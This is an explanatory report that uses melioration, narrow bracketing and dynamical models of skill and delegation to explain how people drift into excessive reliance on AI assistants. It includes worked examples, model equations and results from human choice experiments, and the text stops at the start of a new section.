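# Melioration and narrow bracketing as an explanation of growing overreliance on AI

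## What are melioration and narrow bracketing?

Melioration is the tendency to shift toward whichever option is currently more rewarding, ignoring how the shift affects later rewards. Narrow bracketing is the habit of judging each choice in a series by itself. Psychologists and economists developed the two ideas to explain why people overeat, overwork or overspend while finding little wrong with any single meal, evening or purchase. Growing reliance on AI assistants can look similar, with little wrong in any single use, so both ideas are possible explanations for it.

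Suppose a project manager has to turn down a supplier she likes. The message is awkward, her afternoon is full, and an AI assistant drafts a decent refusal in a minute. A week later she has it reply to an angry customer, because she is angry too. Then she has it write a status update, because the whole thread is already in the chat. After half a year she writes almost no email herself. She had a good reason each time, and she never decided to stop writing her own email. If writing has meanwhile become slower and more unpleasant for her, she didn't take that into account in any of the decisions that caused it.

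The Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein called this kind of situation distributed choice. In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), he observed that nobody picks a moment to become a glutton or an alcoholic; such habits grow out of many minor choices, most of them hardly blameworthy. Together, these choices determine a proportion, such as the share of evenings a person spends at work rather than at home. For the manager, it is her delegation level, the share of her tasks that she hands to AI. Herrnstein and Prelec noted in *Melioration* (1991) that people's complaints about their own choices tend to be about such proportions: they work too hard or not hard enough, exercise too little, spend too much. Their theory implies that distributed choices can go wrong predictably, judged by the person's own preferences rather than an onlooker's.

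### From the matching law to melioration

The theory began with pigeons. Reinforcement, in behavioral psychology, is whatever makes an animal or a person more likely to repeat the behavior that produced it, such as grain for a hungry bird; Herrnstein treats it as the same thing as the economist's utility. In 1961 he proposed the matching law, which relates the reinforcement an animal gets from two options to the way it divides its behavior between them:

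B1 / (B1 + B2) = R1 / (R1 + R2)

Here B1 and B2 are the amounts of behavior the animal gives to each option, measured in pecks or time, and R1 and R2 are the reinforcements it obtains from each. A pigeon that gets three quarters of its food from the left key makes three quarters of its pecks on that key. The equation can be rearranged as R1/B1 = R2/B2, so each unit of behavior yields the same amount of reinforcement on either option. When behavior is measured in time, this ratio is the local reinforcement rate, which is the reinforcement an option has recently yielded divided by the time spent on it.

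Herrnstein counted several hundred experiments, mostly on animals, in which choice roughly followed the law. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* (2021) lists pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans among the species, and says that subjects in most studies "undermatch", choosing the better option less often than the law predicts. Researchers now usually fit a looser version, log(B1/B2) = a·log(R1/R2) + log b, where a measures sensitivity to reward and b a fixed bias toward one side. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) reports that a is about 0.8 for non-human animals, with a very close fit. At that value, if one option is rewarded four times as often as the other, an unbiased animal chooses it about three times as often. There is less evidence on people, and it is more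 mixed.

A law of this kind describes where behavior settles and leaves open how it gets there. Herrnstein and William Vaughan introduced melioration in 1980 to fill the gap. Their proposal was that behavior moves "toward higher local rates of reinforcement", in the wording that Zschache (2016), in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, quotes from them. Elsewhere the two wrote the rule as a differential equation:

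dp1/dt = f(v1 − v2)

Here p1 is the share of choices going to option 1, v1 and v2 are the two local reinforcement rates, and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. So option 1's share grows when its rate is higher than option 2's, shrinks when its rate is lower, and stays the same when the two rates are equal. On many of the schedules used with pigeons, food becomes available as time passes, however often the bird pecks, so extra time on a key yields less and less food per minute. As the bird moves to the better key, the difference between the two rates shrinks to zero and R1/T1 = R2/T2, where T is time, which is the matching law again. But if option 1 keeps the higher rate however much the chooser uses it, it displaces option 2 altogether.

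Zschache points out that the equation can't be used to predict long-run behavior until someone specifies f. *The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) notes that melioration also doesn't specify the period over which the chooser calculates local rates. For the manager, "currently better" could mean better on this email or better over the past month. Zschache completes the rule with a small learning program that averages all past rewards from each option and picks the option with the higher average, except for an occasional random try. The program contains no information about how the rewards come about. Much of melioration's appeal as a description of real behavior is that the chooser needs so little.

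Total reward appears nowhere in the rule, and Herrnstein used a tennis problem to show what this can cost. A player whose opponent has come to the net can lob the ball over him or pass him at the side. Both shots work better as surprises, the lob especially. It wins the point with probability 0.9 when the opponent does not expect it and 0.1 when he fully does; for the passing shot the figures are 0.4 and 0.3. Let p be the share of lobs, and suppose the opponent's expectations follow recent play. Then a lob wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8p and a passing shot with probability 0.3 + 0.1p. Almost everyone to whom Herrnstein put the problem proposed to use whichever shot was working better and to switch when it stopped working. That policy settles where the two are equal, at two thirds lobs, and there the player wins about 37% of the points. The winning rate over both shots together is

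p(0.9 − 0.8p) + (1 − p)(0.3 + 0.1p) = 0.3 + 0.7p − 0.9p²

which peaks at about 39% lobs, where the player wins nearly 44% of the points. Choosing this mix is maximization: taking the combination of options with the highest total payoff over the whole series. It feels odd from the inside. At the best mix a lob wins 59% of the time and a passing shot 34%, and the player must still hit the weaker shot more often than the stronger one, in order to keep the stronger one strong.

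### Internalities

Each lob makes the next one less effective, and the meliorating player ignores this when choosing a shot. Economists call harm to outsiders, such as the harm from a factory's smoke, an externality. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) use the term internality for an effect of a person's choice on their own later payoffs that they ignore or underweight.

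Their illustration is a diner who lives on free hamburger and caviar. He enjoys hamburger the same amount however much of it he has eaten lately, but he quickly tires of caviar. A maximizer rations the caviar so that he always enjoys it more than hamburger. A meliorator eats caviar whenever it appeals to him more than hamburger, until he enjoys it no more than hamburger, so he loses a lasting source of pleasure and gains nothing in return.

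In symbols, let C1 be the caviar he eats in period 1, U1 his utility in that period and U2 his utility in the next. One more unit of caviar adds ∂U1/∂C1 now and changes later utility by ∂U2/∂C1, which is negative. Herrnstein and colleagues let the diner act on the sum

∂U1/∂C1 + μ · ∂U2/∂C1

and eat caviar up to the point where this sum, per dollar if the food has a price, is no higher than what hamburger offers. The weight μ is an index of maximization. At μ = 1 the diner counts the later effect in full; at μ = 0 the second term vanishes and he meliorates. Suppose a portion of caviar is worth 10 now and takes 6 from later meals, while hamburger is worth 7. With μ = 1 the caviar counts as 4 and he eats the hamburger. With μ = 0 it counts as 10. The switch comes at μ = 0.5, so a diner with μ = 0.4 gives real weight to the future and still makes the wrong choice.

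Even at the maximizer's best mix, the option with the hidden downside still looks better each time, just as the caviar still tastes better than the hamburger. If the manager's email has this structure, then even at her ideal delegation level, using the assistant would look better than writing the next message by hand. "The AI would do this one faster" may therefore be true without being evidence that she should delegate more.

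The caviar habit limits itself, because eating caviar too often makes it less enjoyable. Herrnstein and colleagues describe a worse case, the workaholic, whose extra evenings at the office damage relations with family and friends. An evening at home is then worth less than before, so the office looks better by comparison and the person stays even later. In terms of the melioration rule, the habit lowers v2, the payoff of the alternative, which widens the difference v1 − v2. The more harm the habit has done, the more time the person transfers to it, until melioration reaches its equilibrium. The manager's case would be similar if lack of practice makes her own writing slower, because every delegated email would then make the next one more worth delegating. (The example assumes this effect; whether AI use really has it is an empirical question.) More generally, Herrnstein and Prelec's theory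 predicts that people will underinvest in activities whose average payoff rises the more they do them, which plausibly include anything that improves with practice.

Herrnstein and colleagues call melioration "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice, because people fast before a good dinner, put up with boring exercise, and stay off drugs for fear of addiction. They ask instead when μ is high and when it is low. In their experiments, μ depended heavily on how far the task spread the loss over later choices.

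### Narrow and broad bracketing

Bracketing concerns how many choices a person considers at once. It is closer to deliberation than melioration, which even a pigeon can do. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) defines broad bracketing as assessing the consequences of many choices together, and narrow bracketing as making each choice in isolation. One of its examples, retold in *Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025), is smoking. The harm from one cigarette looks negligible next to the pleasure, but the harm from the same habit is hard to dismiss when considered as 365 cigarettes a year.

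However, if the pleasure of each cigarette exceeded its full harm, and the harms just added up, then 365 pleasures would exceed 365 harms and the broader view would change nothing. The broader view can reverse the decision only if the narrow view got something wrong, and there seem to be two main ways for that to happen. First, people may treat a small harm as zero. Suppose each delegated email saves the manager four minutes but makes each of the next hundred texts she has to write herself three seconds slower. She ignores the three seconds, but over a hundred texts they add up to five minutes, which is more than she saved. Second, harm may grow faster than the number of choices. Someone who delegates one email in ten may lose no skill, while someone who delegates nine in ten may lose a good deal. In that case, the typical harm from a single email early on is a poor guide to the harm from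 the habit.

Wong and Feldman mention that people bracket narrowly because working through many choices together takes mental effort, and because they tend to take a problem in the form in which it comes up. Email arrives one message at a time, for example, so the question of who should write the reply also comes up one message at a time. Read and colleagues found that people often fail to bracket broadly even when they easily could. They hold that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices but argue that narrower brackets do better in some situations, so bracketing narrowly is not necessarily an error.

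Narrow bracketing is somewhat loosely defined. Wong and Feldman reran seven of the classic studies and found support for six, but still ask researchers to say more exactly how bracketing differs from framing effects or mental accounting (the habit of sorting money and other things into separate budgets). It is probably safer to treat narrow bracketing as a family of related effects than as one known mechanism.

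Narrow bracketing is also different from melioration, though the two often go together. Suppose the manager adds up a whole year of delegated email but doesn't know that her writing is suffering. Her bracket is broad, but her μ is still zero. Her total would include only the time she has saved, and she might well decide to delegate the rest of her email.

### Three reasons for neglecting a later cost

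The weight μ measures how much a later harm affects behavior but doesn't explain why the effect is so small. The possible reasons look alike in a usage log, because delegation rises gradually in each case. Herrnstein and colleagues separate cognitive causes, where people lack information or cannot use it, from motivational ones, where something lures them against their own interest. With bracketing added, there are three conditions to distinguish.

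The person may not notice the harm. The workaholic may not realize that overwork is hurting life at home, and the manager may have no occasion to find out that her writing has slowed, because she no longer writes. She needs information, and she could get some by occasionally timing herself as she writes an email without the assistant. Adding up the harm from a year of choices does not help her, since she would count each choice's harm as zero, and she has no reason to accept a limit on her use of the assistant when she sees nothing wrong with it.

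Or she may know about the harm and judge it too small to matter every time. She is right that one email won't hurt, and telling her about the three seconds again adds nothing. The remedy is to have her consider many emails together, either by setting a policy for the month or by seeing the yearly total before she chooses. Herrnstein and colleagues describe a similar condition, in which people recognize an indirect consequence but cannot work out what it implies for their choices. In one experiment, they told some subjects outright how their choices affected their pay, but this produced only part of the possible improvement.

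Finally, she may know the full total, agree that it is too high, and hand over the email anyway, because the reply is due now and the harm comes next year. Herrnstein illustrated this with imaginary lotteries. Offered $100 tomorrow or $115 a week later, a fair proportion of people take the $100. Offered the same sums 52 and 53 weeks from now, most of those people switch to the $115. (Herrnstein questioned people informally and says that nobody had run a formal experiment.) He grants that discounting the future at a steady rate can be rational. But at a steady 15% a week, $140,000 in a year would be worth less than $100 tomorrow, and everyone he asked preferred the $140,000. The rate evidently shrinks as the choice moves further off, so the same person is less patient about today than about next year.

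More information or addition won't help someone in this position much, because she already has both. But she can decide while the temptation is still distant. Precommitment means restricting one's later options in advance, and it acts on the same feature of discounting that causes the problem. Herrnstein and colleagues suspect that many customs serve a similar purpose, including the nine-to-five working day, three meals a day, and the single cocktail before supper.

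The three conditions can overlap in one person. Still, a remedy may fail because it targets the wrong one, and an experimenter who tests a single remedy learns little about melioration in general without knowing which condition the subjects were in.

### Two meanings of overreliance

The word "overreliance" also needs a careful definition, because most of the literature on AI uses it for something else. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. In that field, over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Companies use the word this way too. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Microsoft document in which overreliance happens when users accept incorrect or incomplete output, such as when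 a doctor accepts a wrong answer. The study itself describes the risk as emotional or material dependence, so both meanings appear in the same study.

Melioration is relevant to overreliance in the sense of dependence, where a person delegates more than she would choose to if she counted all the effects on her own later results. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, describes over-reliance similarly, as excessive delegation of tasks at the expense of one's own capabilities. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, reserve "overreliance" for failures of judgment in particular instances and use "overdependence" for the pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. They say the two can reinforce each other but can also arise separately.

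The manager's case shows how far the meanings of overreliance can differ. If every draft she accepts is flawless, she never over-relies by the measure common in advice experiments, because she accepts no wrong output. Yet she may delegate much more than she would choose to if she considered all the consequences. More accurate models reduce the number of wrong outputs people accept, but they don't by themselves reduce excessive delegation. They could even increase it, because a better assistant raises the immediate benefit of delegating. Conversely, a colleague who consults an assistant twice a year and accepts one wrong answer has over-relied in the usual sense but has no real habit of relying on it.

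A person can delegate heavily to a tool without overrelying on it. Many people do mental arithmetic more slowly because they use calculators, but Ibrahim and colleagues consider this a minor worry because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Someone who knew all the downsides and still chose the calculator would not be overrelying on it, even if she rarely added anything in her head. Under this definition, identifying overreliance requires comparing how someone uses a tool with how she would choose to use it if she knew the downsides, so a record of how often she uses it is not enough.

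## How can good single decisions add up to too much reliance on AI?

To judge whether the manager delegates too much, we would need to know how each delegated task changes her later work. Nobody knows this for a real person, but in an invented example we can specify the effects and add them up.

### An invented example

Suppose the value of each task the manager finishes depends on how much practice she has had lately. Let s be the share of her last ten tasks that she did without AI. These ten tasks are the averaging window, meaning the past choices that determine her present payoffs. All the numbers are made up:

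- A task she does unaided is worth 4 + 2s points.
- A task she does with AI is worth 5 + 6s points.

Practice raises both values, but it raises the AI-assisted one more if we assume that people who often do the work themselves direct the assistant better and catch more of its mistakes.

AI would always do better than she would on the task in front of her. Its lead is 1 + 4s points, which is 5 when she has done all her recent work herself and still 1 when she has done none of it. So she is right each time she judges that AI would do better.

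Her average tells a different story. If she keeps her share of unaided work steady at s, it is

s(4 + 2s) + (1 − s)(5 + 6s) = 5 + 5s − 4s²

Without AI she averages 6 points a task, and with AI on every task she averages 5. The best mix is s = 0.625, with AI on 37.5% of tasks, where she averages about 6.56. (She can't split ten tasks that way, but AI on four tasks in ten also gives 6.56.)

We can see where she goes wrong by comparing what she gains and loses when she moves one more task to AI. She gains 1 + 4s points immediately. But her share of unaided work is then 0.1 lower for the next ten tasks, so she loses 0.2 points on each unaided task and 0.6 on each AI-assisted one. Over the ten tasks, she loses 2s + 6(1 − s) points.

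| Share of tasks done with AI | Gain now from one more | Cost over the next ten tasks | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 2.8 | +1.4 |
| 37.5% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 4.4 | −1.8 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 5.6 | −4.2 |

So her early uses of AI are worthwhile even after counting all their later effects, but her later uses are not. The gain from each use shrinks because she brings less practice to each AI-assisted task. The later harm grows because more of her tasks are now the kind that suffer most when she is out of practice. She sees only the gain, which never falls to zero.

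Suppose she starts with no AI use and always chooses whichever way of working brings more points on the current task. Her first AI-assisted task brings 11 points, compared with the 6 she is used to. The second brings 10.4, and each of the first nine brings more than she earned without AI. From the eleventh task on, she gets 5 every time. Over the first ten tasks she collects 83 points instead of 60, and this lead doesn't disappear until the 33rd task. A ten-task trial would have looked like a great success. Going back is also unattractive, because a single unaided task now brings 4 points instead of 5. That task would add 0.6 points to each of the next ten, 6 in all, but to notice this benefit she would have to connect those small improvements with the one task that caused them.

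She can rely on AI too much even if she takes some account of the downside. If she gives it half its proper weight (μ = 0.5 in the notation of Herrnstein and colleagues), she settles into using AI for two thirds of her tasks and averages 6.22. If μ is below one sixth, she delegates every task.

A longer window would make the loss from delegating much harder to notice. If practice depended on the last hundred tasks instead of the last ten, one delegated task would lower later AI-assisted ones by 0.06 points each instead of 0.6, though the total loss would be the same.

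A broader bracket helps her only if it includes the right options. If she compared only "AI for everything" with "AI for nothing", she would choose "AI for nothing", which is better than what melioration gives her but still wastes half a point per task. Full delegation leaves her worse off than having no AI. This outcome resembles what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

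Suppose instead that practice doesn't improve AI-assisted work, so an AI-assisted task is always worth 5 points. An unaided task is still worth 4 + 2s, so the two are equal at s = 0.5. The same rule now leads to different outcomes depending on where she starts. If she starts by doing more than half of her tasks herself, unaided work is worth more, so she does still more of it and ends up at 6 points a task. If she starts below half, AI-assisted work is worth more, and she ends up at 5.

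### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyze a situation like this last one, except that skill builds up and fades gradually. In their model, a learner has a skill θ, which determines how well she does unaided on average, and a delegation level p, both between 0 and 1. The AI's skill, θa, stays fixed. Work done at skill θ has an expected loss of (1 − θ)², so perfect skill means no loss and a skill of 0.5 means a loss of 0.25.

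Skill changes according to

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from practice. It grows with the share of tasks she does herself and with the room she has left to improve. The term Δpθ represents forgetting. It grows with the share she delegates and with her current skill, and Δ sets its strength. The factor θ(1 − θ) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

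Delegation changes according to

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

The term in brackets is her own loss minus the AI's, so she delegates more when the AI does better and less when she does. The constant κ sets how fast she reacts. Huang and Vishnoi use an AI skill of 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3 by default.

Consider first a learner whose delegation never changes, perhaps because her employer prescribes it. Her skill then settles at

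(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

whatever positive skill below 1 she started with. At the default decay, this is 0.82 if she delegates 10% of her tasks, 0.54 at 30% and 0.33 at 50%. Delegation costs her skill, but each delegation level has only one stable skill level, and a little more delegation means a little less skill.

If she adjusts her delegation to results, there are two stable outcomes. In one she has full skill and delegates nothing (θ = 1, p = 0). In the other she has no skill and delegates everything (θ = 0, p = 1). Between them lies a point where nothing changes, because she and the AI do equally well and practice exactly offsets forgetting:

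θ = θa, p = (1 − θa) / (1 − θa + Δθa)

With the default parameters, this point is θ = 0.5 and p = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. It is a saddle, a balance point that states approach from some directions and leave in others. A learner reaches it only if she starts exactly on a curve through it that separates the two outcomes. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this curve rises with skill, so each skill level has one critical delegation level. Learners who start above that level end with no skill, and those who start below it end with full skill.

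Solving the equations numerically with the default values gives these approximate critical levels:

| Starting skill | Critical delegation level |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 53% |

A small difference in how much beginners delegate can lead to opposite outcomes. Take two learners with a skill of 0.4, one of whom delegates 30% of her tasks and the other 20%. The AI is better than both of them, so both start to delegate more. Their skill also rises at first, so for a while an observer would see the same pattern in both. The first learner's skill peaks at about 0.43. By then she delegates around 40% of her tasks and practices too little to offset forgetting, so her skill declines. The second learner's delegation peaks just below 25%. Her skill passes 0.5, she starts to do better than the AI, and she gradually stops using it.

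In this model, the first learner ends up worse off because she adjusts to her results. If she had kept to 30% regardless of them, her skill would have settled at 0.54, above the AI's.

### The melioration rule in the model

The delegation equation is the melioration rule with a multiplier. Let the payoff of a way of working be 1 minus its expected loss, and write vAI for the payoff of delegated work and vown for the payoff of unaided work. The bracket in the equation then equals vAI − vown, so that

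dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · (vAI − vown)

Herrnstein and Vaughan's rule, dp1/dt = f(v1 − v2), does not specify f. Here f is the difference between the payoffs, multiplied by κp(1 − p). This multiplier is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so it affects how fast delegation changes but not the direction. The equation omits the effect of p on later skill, so in Herrnstein and colleagues' terms, the learner's μ is zero.

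Huang and Vishnoi derive the equation by letting the learner adjust p step by step to reduce her current loss. They don't mention melioration or the matching law, so the correspondence is this report's inference from comparing the two equations.

The multiplier itself has a precedent in the melioration literature. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* writes melioration as the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, in which an option's share grows in proportion to that share and to how far the option's payoff exceeds the average payoff. With two options, option 1 exceeds the average by (1 − p1)(v1 − v2), so its share changes at the rate

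dp1/dt = ηp1(1 − p1)(v1 − v2)

where η is a learning rate. This has the same form as the delegation equation. The paper derives it from a large family of rules for how reward might change the connections between neurons, and notes that η may vary over time as long as it stays positive.

*When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* uses a version without the factor p(1 − p), in which the choice probability changes in proportion to the difference in average returns. The two versions differ mainly when p is near 0 or 1. With the factor, someone who hardly ever uses AI changes slowly even if AI is far better, which seems reasonable because they rarely see what it can do.

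Melioration also doesn't specify the period over which options are compared, so *The active time model of concurrent choice* tried 15, 30 and 60 time units in its simulations of pigeons. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the learner compares her options over a period so short that her skill hardly changes. If she judged her own work by a longer record, she would be slower to notice a decline in her skill, and would probably delegate less during that decline than the model predicts.

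In Herrnstein's tennis problem, melioration drew the player toward the point where both shots worked equally well. Here, from most positions near the point where the learner and the AI do equally well, melioration moves the learner further away. Delegating another task makes the learner worse but doesn't change how good the AI is, so the AI's lead grows with use, as the office's did for the workaholic.

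### Why better AI can lead to less skill

A better AI outperforms more skilled people, so a learner has to become more skilled before her own results give her a reason to cut back on using it. Meanwhile, she gets less practice because the AI does more of her work. Huang and Vishnoi prove that increasing the AI's skill never raises the critical delegation level, whatever the person's skill.

With an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle is at θ = 0.5 and p = 0.33, so a learner of skill 0.5 has a critical level of 33%. With an AI skill of 0.8 and the same decay, the saddle moves to θ = 0.8 and p = 0.11. Since the critical level rises with the learner's skill, it is now at most 11% for a learner of skill 0.5. The paper also proves that for any learner who delegates at all and has less than perfect skill, some AI is good enough to put her on the losing side.

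Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar result with a separate model. Their delegation equation compares AI capability with human capability and adds social pressure from other people's AI use. It also has two stable outcomes with a saddle between them. They simulated groups of 100 people at different levels of AI capability. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80, but was 0.16 when AI capability was 0.90. In the equations, the state without delegation stays stable until the AI is perfect. In the simulation, human capability falls sharply at a lower AI capability because random variation pushes individuals across the boundary between the two outcomes, and they don't come back.

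Better AI also makes the problem harder to notice. Huang and Vishnoi compare a learner who has AI with an otherwise identical learner who doesn't. In their standard case, both start with a skill of 0.4, and the learner with AI delegates 30% of her tasks. At first her average loss is 0.327, against 0.36 without AI, so she is visibly better off. But they prove that any learner who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually reach a point where she does worse than the learner without AI from then on. This happens, at the latest, when the learner without AI becomes as skilled as the AI.

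That takes much longer when the AI is more skilled. According to the skill equation, a learner who starts at 0.4 and never delegates needs about seven times as long to catch up with an AI of skill 0.8 as with one of skill 0.5, and about fifteen times as long with one of skill 0.9. These figures are upper limits on how long the advantage can last, but Huang and Vishnoi's computed crossing times also rise sharply with AI skill. Someone who evaluates an assistant over a fixed trial period is therefore more likely to miss the later loss if the assistant is good.

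How much worse off she ends up than her twin depends on which side of the boundary she started. On the good side, the gap shrinks toward zero, because both twins approach full skill and the one with AI only takes longer. On the bad side, the gap remains, because she ends with the AI's loss of (1 − θa)² on every task while her twin's loss approaches zero. That gap is 0.25 with an AI skill of 0.5 but only 0.0025 with an AI skill of 0.95, so the low-skill outcome may not be much of a loss when the AI is very good.

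### When comparison leads away from AI

Melioration does not inherently favor using AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner who gets better results on her own delegates less, practices more and may end up not using AI at all. She considers only current results, but this happens to serve her well because those results lead her to practice.

Being better than the AI does not always prevent overreliance. Suppose a learner of skill 0.7 delegates 80% of her tasks to an AI of skill 0.5. Every comparison favors her own work, so she delegates less. But with so little practice, her skill falls faster than her delegation, and once it drops below 0.5, the comparisons favor the AI and she starts to delegate more. To avoid this, she would have needed to react faster. Huang and Vishnoi show that a higher κ, meaning quicker adjustment to results, protects people who are better than the AI by raising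 their critical level, but harms people who are worse by lowering theirs.

If the learner overestimates the AI, she keeps delegating at skill levels where her own work is already better, and more starting points lead to low skill. Underestimating the AI has the opposite effect.

What the person counts as a result determines whether the comparison can turn against AI. Huang and Vishnoi remark that the loss may include time and effort as well as accuracy, but their model assumes that a person's loss goes to zero with enough practice, which is doubtful for time. The manager may become a better writer than the assistant and stop delegating if she judges drafts by quality, but if she judges them by speed, an assistant that takes a minute will always be faster, however well she writes. AI then wins every comparison, as in the invented example. The nearest equivalent in the model is the limiting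 case of a perfect AI, in which every learner who delegates anything ends up delegating everything. The drift toward AI should therefore be strongest where people delegate for convenience, and weaker where they care about quality and can judge it.

### What the models assume

Huang and Vishnoi chose their equations partly because they could solve them, and they checked whether the two outcomes depend on that choice. Making the AI good at some tasks and bad at others does not change the average behavior, because a single equivalent skill can replace its varying performance. The two outcomes also still occur with other loss functions, with random noise in the learner's comparisons, and with two separate skills. But they proved the theorems only for the main model, and several of these checks rely on simulation.

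In one variant of the model, the learner learns something from the AI's output. If she delegates everything, her skill then settles at βθa/(β + Δ) instead of zero, where β is the strength of this learning. With the default values and β = 1, she would keep a skill of 0.17. A skill of exactly zero is therefore best seen as a result of the simplest version of the model, and the more robust prediction is that her skill ends up much lower than it could have been.

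In another variant, which is closer to the invented example, the quality of AI-assisted work depends partly on the user's own skill. The saddle stays where it was, but the AI's lead or deficit shrinks, so delegation responds less strongly. If the quality depends entirely on the user, AI makes no difference to the result and the drift disappears. A user who is more skilled than the AI still does better alone in this variant, whereas in the invented example AI always adds something.

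Whether the best policy is a mix depends on that assumption. In the invented example, the best mix beats both extremes because practice makes AI-assisted work more valuable. In the main Huang and Vishnoi model, the best long-run policy is not to delegate, because a learner who practices enough becomes perfect. The same issue arose in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026), which simulated 1,000 artificial agents whose baseline rate of AI use was 100%, zero or 50%. Agents who always used AI kept minimal skill. At first, no group did better than the stronger of human and AI working alone in any of 2,640 combinations of settings. When Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill improve AI-assisted output, 46% of runs did better. They also assumed that dependency feeds back into how often the agents use AI, so the simulation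 isn't evidence that real people drift into heavier use.

These are models of what would happen under certain assumptions, and their default values are not estimates from real people. Huang and Vishnoi explain how one could estimate these values, but they illustrate the procedure with made-up data. In that data, a learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% over four periods while her skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. With an AI skill of 0.8, the fitted boundary puts her on the low-skill side from the start.

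Doing this with real people would require randomly assigning them tasks that they must do without AI. Otherwise the researcher would see only the tasks people chose to do themselves, which may well be the ones they do best. It would count against the model if a person's position relative to the boundary did not predict her later unaided performance, if early reliance made no difference among people of equal initial skill, or if better AI did not lower the critical delegation level.

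The assumption that delegation erodes skill also needs evidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that surveys taken at one point in time link heavier AI use with lower critical-thinking outcomes but don't show that anyone's skill declined. The link may exist because people with weaker skills use AI more, as the delegation equation predicts.

The two models' agreement on the two stable outcomes is weak support, because both contain the same feedback. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the two outcomes or the threshold. They estimated each decay rate from a single measured decline, so the fit could not have failed. They also fitted their skill equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption in place of delegation. Even if that substitute is acceptable, they did not let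 adoption respond to falling skill. This fit therefore leaves out the step from lower skill to more delegation, without which the model would have only one stable outcome.

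## Do people drift into worse choices when the cost is spread out?

The models assume that people ignore how their choices affect their later payoffs. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which choices earn the most.

Animals do badly on such tests. Herrnstein and colleagues report that rats or pigeons in a typical experiment lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards by more or less meliorating. Fewer experiments have tested people, and the results depend a good deal on how the task is designed.

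### A fast key that slows both keys

Herrnstein and colleagues' 1993 paper describes the earliest of the human experiments, from 1986. Seventeen people chose between two keys. Whenever a light was on, pressing either key earned two cents, and then the light went off for a while. After 100 practice choices, they had ten minutes to earn real money. The experimenters advised them to complete as many trials as possible but didn't explain what determined how long the light stayed off.

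The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew with the share of key 1 among the last ten choices. With made-up figures, someone who has pressed only key 2 might wait six seconds each time. Someone who has pressed only key 1 might wait nine seconds, and would wait eleven if she then tried key 2. Key 1 is faster on every press, yet a person earns the most by avoiding it until the last few choices, whose effects on later waits fall outside the session. A person who always pressed key 1 would earn 67% as much as one who always pressed key 2.

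None of the 17 found the best strategy. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten. *Experiments on Stable Suboptimality in Individual Behavior* reports a similar outcome from a task in which melioration meant making the least efficient choices possible. A large majority of the subjects learned to make those choices, with no plausible benefit to offset the money they lost.

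These results don't show whether the subjects missed the effect on later waits or were too impatient to act on it. To find out more, the experimenters had to vary the task.

### The money machine

In the 1993 experiments, volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago operated a "money machine" on a computer screen. Pressing an arrow key released a coin from the left or right hopper into a collector that displayed the running total. In the basic version, the value of each coin appeared on the hopper, and subjects had 150 practice runs followed by 400 for money. Sessions lasted about an hour or less and paid roughly $10. In the typical experiment, a consistent maximizer earned about 50% more than a consistent meliorator.

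The value of a coin, or in some versions the time it took to fall, depended on the subject's last N choices, where N is the averaging window. As in the invented example of the manager's tasks, a longer window spreads the loss from a bad choice over more of the choices that follow, without changing the total.

To compare tasks with different payoffs, Herrnstein and colleagues scored each subject on two indices. Let c be the subject's share of choices to the right-hand hopper, MAX the share that earns the most, and MEL the share at which melioration would settle. Then

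maximization index = 1 − |MAX − c| / |MAX − MEL|

melioration index = 1 − |MEL − c| / |MAX − MEL|

A score of 1 means the subject chose exactly as that rule predicts. In Experiment 1, MAX was about 0.86 and MEL about 0.20, so a subject who chose the right-hand hopper 73% of the time would score 0.80 for maximization and 0.20 for melioration. Someone who pressed keys at random would score 0.45 and 0.55. Scores near one half are therefore hard to interpret, because the subject may be following neither rule.

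The main results below are from the second half of each session. "Parallel" means that one option was better by a fixed amount whatever the subject had done before, as in the 1986 experiment.

| Experiment | What past choices changed | Averaging window | Melioration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin value | 6 | 0.17 |
| 1 | Coin value | 20 | 0.31 |
| 2, first session | Coin value | 6 | 0.47 |
| 2, first session | Coin value | 20 | 0.73 |
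| 3, parallel | Coin value | 10 | 0.31 |
| 3, parallel | Falling time | 10 | 0.78 |
| 4, earning coins | Falling time | 3 | 0.46 |
| 4, earning coins | Falling time | 10 | 0.85 |

### Spreading the cost more thinly

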